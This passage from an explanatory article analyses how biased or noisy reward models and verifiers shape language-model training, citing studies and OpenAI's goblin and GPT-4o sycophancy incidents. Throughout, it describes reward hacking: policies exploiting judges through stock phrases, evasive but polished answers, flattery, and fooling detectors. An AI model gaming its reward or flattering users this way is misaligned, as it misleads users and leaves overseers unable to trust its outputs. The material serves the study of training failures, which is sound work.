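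If the base model already gave the list a 60% probability, the odds start at 1.5 to 1. Training at λ = 0.5 multiplies them by 7.4, which gives 11.1 to 1, or 92%. The base model's bias and the reward model's bias therefore multiply. If the base model had given the list only 40%, training would still have raised it to 83%. When a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same base model, both may be biased in the same direction, because reward models inherit value biases from their base models.

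A bias can also outweigh a real difference in value. Suppose an honest answer is worth one point more than an evasive one, but the verifier gives the evasive one 1.5 extra points because it is smoother. The evasive answer then scores half a point higher, and training at λ = 0.5 raises its probability from 50% to 73%. With only half a point of bias, the honest answer would lead by the same margin. So a small bias is harmless when one answer is much better, but it can decide between answers of nearly equal value. Many questions about values have several acceptable answers, so they are particularly exposed to small biases.

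GRPO can enlarge a small bias further when it divides by the spread of a group's scores. If two of four equally honest answers score 0.71 instead of 0.70 because they contain a list, the division turns the answers' differences from the group's mean into +1 and −1, the same signal the policy would get from scores of 1 and 0. GRPO enlarges random differences just as much, but these favour different features from one group to the next and mostly cancel out, while the bonus for lists favours the same feature every time.

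### Why random errors mostly slow learning

For a verifier that only approves or rejects, one number describes how much signal is left after random errors:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of compliant answers and wrongly approves 20% of violations, a compliant answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a violation receives 0.2. The gap, J, is 0.7, which is smaller than the gap of 1 under a perfect verifier but still favours the compliant answer. Over many samples, the individual mistakes average out and the gap remains.

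Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a theory of GRPO. They showed that the total probability a policy gives to wrong answers shrinks when J is positive, stays constant when J is zero and grows when J is negative. In the theory, noise with a positive J changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

To test this, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They checked each program the model wrote with unit tests, flipped some of the results at random, and used no KL penalty. The table shows the share of new problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

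| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, although the theory predicts the same direction of learning for both rows. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

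With a KL penalty, they would not catch up, however long they ran. Random error shrinks the average reward gap between compliant and noncompliant answers from 1 to J, so the best policy multiplies the odds of a compliant answer by exp(J/λ) instead of exp(1/λ). If one compliant and one noncompliant answer start out equally likely and λ = 0.5, the compliant answer's probability rises to 88% with a perfect verifier but only 80% with a verifier whose J is 0.7. Random error therefore has much the same effect as a heavier KL penalty, and a developer who knew J could compensate by lowering λ. In this example, lowering it to 0.35 would bring the probability back to 88%.

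A positive overall J can hide a negative J on a particular point. For example, one reward model that Fein and colleagues tested almost never favoured the hedged version of a wrong maths answer. Its signal on whether to admit doubt about a wrong answer was almost completely reversed, so a longer training run would only make the policy less likely to admit doubt.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

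Verifier bias breaks the assumption behind J that the error rates stay fixed. As training changes the answers, it also changes how often the verifier is wrong.

Return to the dealer's chatbot, and suppose that at first 2% of its answers disclose the collision in full, 8% are evasive but open with a tribute to honesty, and 90% are plainly evasive. One verifier makes random errors, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%. A second verifier judges everything correctly except that it approves every tribute to honesty. Its false-positive rate is 8 in 98, or about 8%, and it never rejects a compliant answer, so it looks like the better verifier. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

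| Verifier | J before training | Full disclosure at λ = 0.2 | Full disclosure at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0.70 | 40% | 96% |
| Approves every tribute to honesty | 0.92 | 19% | 20% |

Under the second verifier, disclosures and tributes earn the same reward, so they keep their starting ratio of one to four while other answers dwindle. Disclosures can therefore never exceed 20% of answers, however long the training or weak the penalty. By the end of training at λ = 0.2, three quarters of all answers are evasive tributes, the verifier's false-positive rate has risen from 8% to 93%, and J has fallen from 0.92 to 0.07, so anyone choosing between the verifiers from an audit before training would have picked the wrong one.

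Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies. They argue that the harm a verifier's errors do depends less on how often they occur than on their structure, above all on whether the policy can find and reproduce what triggers them. Most of the studies concern mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against a key or a set of tests. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a model from the Qwen family.

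The cleanest evidence in the synthesis comes from controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two small language models on decimal arithmetic, a task for which the researchers could always compute the right answer. They built specific faults into a perfect verifier and compared its reward with the true success rate.

Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and went on learning. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer, only caused a longer delay. One model learned to answer in another language, and the other learned to confuse the language detector.

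Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from and stopped improving. A second verifier accepted half that range, covering errors on only one side of the right answer. It was wrong less often at the start than the first verifier but produced a worse model, probably because it pushed every estimate in the same direction.

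When a verifier approved any answer containing a particular word, the effect on the policy depended on the word. With one word, the policy's success rate stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. That word belongs to a style of answer in which the model usually reasoned correctly. With another word, the success rate fell to 0.6% because the word led the model to write out a calculation it couldn't run and then give an arbitrary number.

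Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a feature's conditional advantage, the average true advantage (the correct score, rescaled as in GRPO) of the answers that contain it. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are honest, so an honest answer has an advantage of +1 and a dishonest one −1. If only 30% of the answers that open with a tribute to honesty are honest, the tribute's conditional advantage is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. In the experiments, frequent features with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before the policy could exploit them.

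A developer could estimate both quantities before training by sampling answers from the policy and having people grade those that contain a suspect feature, but it is hard to know which features to suspect.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier also helped. With one use every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For the dealer, that would mean a chatbot that needlessly praises honesty before disclosing the collision, which is tolerable. But a perfect verifier of honesty doesn't exist, and careful human review of every second batch would be very expensive.

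### How far the laboratory results carry over

Faults that researchers build in are easier to exploit than many natural ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families using real unit tests that accept some wrong programs. The share of false positives did not grow in any of them, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts for a verifier with a positive J. Yet in a run where average performance on new problems stayed within the expected range, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these clustered on certain tasks. A value verifier that judges one topic badly could similarly pass a test of average quality.

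Training against other natural verifiers had much worse results. Gupta and Joshi describe an LLM judge that approved answers containing only a stock opening phrase. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of such a phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Different kinds of verifier also tend to err in different directions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that in mathematics, rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, while LLM judges give credit to wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on one maths benchmark, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. These rates give a J of 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for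 the LLM. Values have no answer key, so a developer usually has to rely on the more lenient kind of verifier.

The 2025 paper also tests a correction in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. This gives a running estimate of the false-negative rate, which the algorithm uses to rescale its updates. The correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected checker. Gupta and Joshi point out that such corrections assume the same error rate for every correct answer, and that nobody has tried them against false positives that a policy can exploit. Such corrections also failed in another study where the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

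Random errors aren't always harmless either. In one reviewed study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths benchmark by only about four points. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen models, so the tolerance for noise may partly be a trait of that family.

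The evidence closest to value judgements comes from the few studies in which an LLM judge graded open-ended answers against a rubric. In one, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to find those less closely tied to the task. In another, a weak judge graded medical answers, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share didn't grow. But when judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts, so a better judge can't make up for a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

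### Over-optimisation

With reward models, the same problem shows up as over-optimisation. The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study done at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting human verdicts throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model to measure whether the answers had really improved.

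The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. For this method, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d · (a − c · d), where d = √KL

The KL divergence measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and a and c are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of a = 1 and c = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16. The researchers chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve that includes a logarithm.

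Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, each extra proxy point raises the expected gold score by half a point. Since the gold score did fall, the proxy's errors must have had some other form. They may have grown larger on unusual answers, or depended on features that the policy could learn to produce.

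The experiment also can't detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share. If both overrate long answers, the gold score rises as the answers get longer, and this counts as an improvement. People might have seen the quality fall much earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

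Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

gain ∝ √(smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

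Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters tested the role of data. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, though for the smallest proxy an ordinary logarithm fitted about as well. These experiments selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. The gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results, so more data could only bring a proxy closer to the gold model. If human annotators supplied the labels and preferred flattery, more of their comparisons would teach the proxy that preference more precisely.

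### Why low error and high accuracy are not enough

A reward model can be almost perfect on its test data and still produce a bad policy. Suppose the dealer's chatbot gives a bizarre answer once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model wrongly gives this answer three points and correctly gives every other answer zero. Its average error on answers from the starting policy is 0.0003 points, and a test on 10,000 samples would miss the fault more than a third of the time. At λ = 0.2, however, training multiplies the odds of the bizarre answer by exp(15), or about 3.3 million, and the chatbot then gives it 99.7% of the time.

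In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a given source of data, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees a policy with low regret. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error above zero, there are sources of data for which a reward model can stay within that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. This happens because training moves the policy toward answers that the test data hardly covered. Similar results hold with a KL penalty. The proof shows that such failures are possible but doesn't establish how common they are.

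One response is to estimate rewards pessimistically for unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a deliberately cautious reward estimate succeeds. The guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still barely change the policy, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, which is what most benchmarks measure. Suppose one reward model scores four answers, from best to worst, at 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498, and another scores them at 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. The first model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the second gets one pair wrong. But at λ = 0.2, the first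 model's scores would raise the odds of the best answer over the worst by only 1.5%, whereas the second model's would multiply them by 33.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance of the scores. In the example, the variance is 100,000 times smaller for the first model, so this lower bound is about 46 times higher. They also prove that a policy can improve arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen because accuracy in this theorem counts all pairs of possible answers equally, including answers the policy would almost never give.

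Multiplying every score by 1,000 would fix the example, but it wouldn't help with a reward model that separates one policy's answers well and another's poorly, which the researchers show can happen. They also report that experiments with standard algorithms, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, agree with the theory, which suggests that GRPO's rescaling of each group's scores doesn't remove the problem.

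For values, the source of the variance in a reward model's scores also matters. A reward model might score honest answers only slightly higher than evasive ones, but polished answers two points higher than plain ones. If the honest answer in every benchmark pair is at least as polished as the evasive one, the reward model will have perfect accuracy and its scores will vary widely. A policy trained against it would quickly become polished but learn almost nothing about honesty.

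### Does a stronger KL penalty help?

Raising λ weakens the influence of bias and of true value by the same factor. In the example of the paragraph and the list, λ = 2 would have given the list a probability of 62% instead of 88%. But if an honest answer had led an evasive one by one point of true value, λ = 2 would have limited the honest answer to 62% too. When bias puts the evasive answer half a point ahead, no positive λ makes the honest answer more likely than the evasive one. The evasive answer gets 92% at λ = 0.2, 73% at λ = 0.5 and still 56% at λ = 2.

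The penalty protects better against errors on rare answers. The bizarre answer from the last example makes up more than half of the policy's output only if its three undeserved points, divided by λ, exceed the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.2. At λ = 0.5 the result is only 6, and the answer's share stays below 4%. A KL penalty can therefore keep a policy from adopting strange exploits while doing little about a bias toward common features such as length, flattery or a familiar political lean.

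Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever penalty they used. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, and it raised the proxy score without a matching gain in quality, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that when J is negative, a penalty can stop a policy from collapsing completely, but the policy still settles at a point worse than where it started because the verifier is still misleading.

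### Do ensembles of reward models help?

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose one of three models scores lists one point too high and the other two are unbiased. Averaging cuts the bias to a third of a point, and at λ = 0.2 the list's share falls from 99.3% to 84%. Taking the lowest of the three scores removes the extra point, but it also keeps in full any penalty that only one model applies, such as a point off hedged answers.

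Neither method removes a bias that all the members share. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues, whom they cite, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". LLM judges' errors overlap a great deal. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. By the usual formula for averaging correlated errors, this implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. More refined ways of combining judges gave mixed results, and neither of the two studies that Gupta and Joshi review tested them in reinforcement learning.

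Building an ensemble's members from different base models should help when those models have opposite biases, as when Llama-based reward models favoured agency and Gemma-based ones favoured communion. It would help less with honesty about uncertainty, because the five reward models that penalised hedged answers in Fein and colleagues' tests came from three model families.

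## What have models learned to say from biased rewards?

A biased reward can teach a language model not to give correct answers that it can produce. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models in 814 runs with different verifiers and tested which of the verifiers' errors carried over to new questions. The questions were factual, so the results apply to values only by analogy, but their known answers let the researchers measure what each model lost, which would be much harder with values.

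### How twelve verdicts cost a model a whole category

The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had to answer short questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the verifier accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected reward only when the verifier was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and 120 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty. The researchers then tested the model on about 750 other questions.

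Some runs used an answer key as the verifier. Others used an LLM judge about the size of the policy, which was given the question and the answer and returned a probability that the answer was right. With a pass mark of 0.5, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. Training a model to admit ignorance requires a stricter judge, so Yue and Vance raised the pass mark until the judge accepted only about 35% of the answers. For Llama, this took a pass mark of 0.98. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

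Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance also tested Llama on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day capitals. After training, it refused to give 98% of those 187, but only 1% of the 65. For example, it named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples before training, but answered "I don't know" after each of the six training runs.

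Some of this loss came from strictness alone. The researchers graded with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random, until the models abstained as often as those trained by strict judges. Llama still refused about half of the questions on former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, the researchers copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions, trained without the judge, and changed only the verdicts on those twelve correct answers.

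| Source of the copied rejections | Rejected out of the twelve | Known capitals Llama refuses | Known capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Mistral judge (accepts 35% of answers) | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict Mistral judge | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict Mistral judge | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict Mistral judge | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Lenient Qwen judge (accepts as many answers as the key) | 0 | 5% | Not tested |
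| Lenient Qwen judge | 12 | 90% | Not tested |

The lenient judge gives the clearest evidence, because strictness explains very little of the loss there. Each percentage averages only two or three runs, and Llama's 31% is the average of 9% and 54%. But in the lenient comparison, the runs with all twelve answers rejected lost 79% to 100% of the capitals, while the runs with none rejected lost at most 13%.

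After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to name. When Yue and Vance prevented it from producing the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of them. The judge could probably have given many of the answers it rejected, too. On another set of questions, it could answer 67% to 81% of those where it had rejected a correct answer.

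### Why accuracy and abstention rates hid the loss

In the lenient comparison, Llama abstained on 8% of new questions when the verifier accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it rejected them. A developer watching the abstention rate would have thought the model that lost a category was slightly less cautious than the one that kept it.

The models trained with strict judges were no easier to diagnose. For every 100 new questions, they refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. The judges' errors changed which questions the models refused but hardly changed how many. If 20 of 1,000 test questions concern former states, a model can refuse all 20, answer 20 others that it would otherwise have refused, and have the same totals.

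Developers can find such a loss by counting refusals separately for each kind of question, if they think of the right kinds. Yue and Vance also recommend a check before training, in which developers collect the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, score them with the judge, and count the rejections for each kind of question. For Llama, this count predicted fairly well which of ten kinds of question the model would refuse after training with strict judges (a rank correlation of 0.65). With lenient judges, it predicted almost nothing (0.14), partly because there were few refusals to rank.

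### What carries over to new questions

The trained models were often more extreme than their judges. A strict judge built on the open model OLMo accepted 16% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day ones. If the policy can recognise the kind of question but can't predict the verdict on a particular answer, answering earns an average reward of 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. The best policy would then refuse every question about former states and answer every question about present-day ones. The trained model came close, refusing 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

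This calculation doesn't explain every case. The lenient Qwen judge accepted 70% of Llama's correct answers about former states, yet the models trained with it refused 42% of these questions on average, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%. Yue and Vance also report that a rule based on expected reward did not explain the differences between judges.

Besides correct answers about capitals, the strict judges had rejected many correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". On 2,569 new questions, Llama models trained with these judges refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had previously answered correctly and consistently. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

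The verifier's errors about individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. In one test, the verifier approved 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that left no pattern for a model to learn. After training, it approved 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to training questions, because the policies had memorised which ones earned a reward. On new questions, it approved 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

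Training with a verifier that had the answer key didn't help much on new questions either. The trained models were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than an untrained model that sampled 32 answers and abstained when they disagreed. Using the answer key corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. Models did pick up the form of answer that a verifier rewarded, though. When it rewarded long answers, they gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

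So a policy generalises what it can recognise in a question or in its own answer. This is worrying for values because many of the verifier biases already described depend on recognisable features such as topic, dialect or viewpoint. A value discriminator that often rejects acceptable answers about religion might teach a policy to avoid the subject entirely, and the policy's average compliance score might not show it.

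Yue and Vance tried to extend the experiment to open-ended requests. They had two judges score the untrained models' answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in particular categories, so the researchers had no blind spot to study and trained no models. No one has yet tested whether a value verifier would have such blind spots or whether a policy would learn them.

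### Do juries, stronger judges or self-voting prevent it?

Yue and Vance compared several possible remedies on the same questions. The table shows the true reward on new questions and the share of known former-state capitals that the trained models refused to name. The true reward is scored with verified answers, and is 100 if every answer is right and 50 if the model always says "I don't know".

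| Verifier | True reward, Qwen | True reward, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen judge, pass mark of 0.5 | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Vote of five judges, accepts 35% | 65.5 | 67.6 | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen judge shown the correct answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
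| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| The model's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |

The jury of five judges, each from a different developer, still had the blind spot because its members tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states, even though it was better on average than any single member at telling right answers from wrong ones.

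A jury might help if the developer used its accuracy to be more lenient. Yue and Vance calculated that a more lenient jury could approve as few wrong answers as a moderately strict single judge while rejecting only two to four of the twelve, compared with four to eight for single judges. They didn't train a model with such a jury.

Showing the judge the correct answer removed the problem at the ordinary pass mark and gave some of the highest rewards in the table. But when the researchers tightened the same judge until it accepted only 35% of answers, Llama refused to name about 73% of the former-state capitals it had previously named correctly. A judge this strict must reject many correct answers even when it is given the correct answer. If 83% of a model's answers are right and the judge accepts only 35% of all answers, it must reject at least 58% of the right ones.

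The researchers also tried keeping the pass mark at 0.5 and raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. The blind spot mostly disappeared. But because a lenient judge still rewards wrong answers, whatever the reward for abstaining, Qwen answered 33% of questions wrongly, compared with 16% when it trained on the answer key with the same 0.85 reward.

When judging values, the closest thing to a correct answer is evidence about the case, such as the used car's service record. Such evidence would help in judging factual honesty, but it wouldn't determine what counts as respectful or fair.

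Claude Sonnet 5.5 did as well without seeing the correct answer as the judge that saw it. It is much more capable than the models it trained, so it could be more lenient and still catch mistakes. A company training its most capable model has no judge with that advantage. In other work, stronger verifiers have also improved models less than their accuracy would suggest. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study they review, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were harder to exploit, but the policies learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge measuring their progress.

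### Letting the model vote on its own answers

The method in the last row of the table uses neither labels nor a judge. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of model and dataset, this method came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key on average. It also preserved about nine in ten of the capitals, because the untrained model's answers showed less uncertainty about former states than the strict judges' verdicts did.

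The method depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. Qwen was overconfident on one dataset, where answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time. The vote rewarded those answers, and the trained model scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold.

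Longer training may be a bigger problem. Gupta and Joshi review studies in which a model keeps voting on its own answers during training, and the votes determine its reward. In one run, the accuracy of this reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance collected their votes once, before training, and stopped after 120 steps, so they largely avoided this feedback loop.

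A model's own majority answer is a poor standard for values. If 2% of the answers from the dealer's chatbot disclose the collision and 98% evade the question, majority voting will reward evasion. Self-voting avoids adding an outside judge's uncertainty, but it can't correct a bias the model already has.

### Where the figure of two independent votes comes from

The estimate that nine leading judges provide about two independent votes, which Gupta and Joshi cite, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. The number of independent votes then depends on the average correlation between two judges' errors:

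independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation. With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. The rounded figure of two votes implies a correlation of 0.44. The measured correlation is a little lower, so the most votes that any number of such judges could be worth rises from 2.3 to about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7%, below the best judge's 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

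Kohli's definition of an error makes the estimate harder to apply to values. A third of the pairs came from those the 100 people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Comparing sentences is also quite different from judging compliance with a value, although a test on pairs of chatbot answers gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes. Finally, Kohli measured panels used for evaluation and did not train a policy against them.

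*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat higher number for another panel, in which ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 and were worth 3.51 independent judges. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore helped, but the models still shared many errors. The number of independent judges a panel is worth depends on the panel and the task, but both estimates are far below the actual number of judges.

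### The goblin habit

Training can also make a model say something more often, and in two cases the result reached ChatGPT's ordinary users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that setting.

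OpenAI used its coding agent to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but the mathematics of the KL penalty shows that a modest, consistent bonus can be enough to change what a model writes.

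The company had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. The Nerdy prompt may have made the habit more common, but the policy uses the same parameters with every prompt, and the reward did not train it to restrict the habit to one personality.

Reusing the model's outputs probably spread the habit. OpenAI fine-tuned models on text that earlier models had generated, some of which contained the rewarded words. When it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and it identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

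OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also told the model in its coding instructions to avoid mentioning the creatures. A biased reward can keep affecting models after it is removed, through data that an earlier model wrote.

This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't describe a training run that removed only the creature bonus. The comparison of scores and the habit's concentration in one personality still make the reward a convincing cause of the original habit, but the evidence for how it spread is more circumstantial. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. If a reward had made answers slightly more deferential to authority, nobody could have found the change by searching for a word.

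### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI called its GPT-4o update overly flattering in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A copy of the post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

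In the later post, OpenAI says it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company says that its changes together weakened a primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It doesn't claim that the ratings alone caused the problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and user ratings add two. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it changes the total by −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 points. If flattering and plain answers start out equally likely and λ = 0.2, the best policy flatters 12% of the time under the first set of weights and 73% under the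 second, even though neither signal has become more biased.

The evidence that the reward was responsible is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also included fresher data and changes to memory. The company thought each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the problem in combination with the others. It didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

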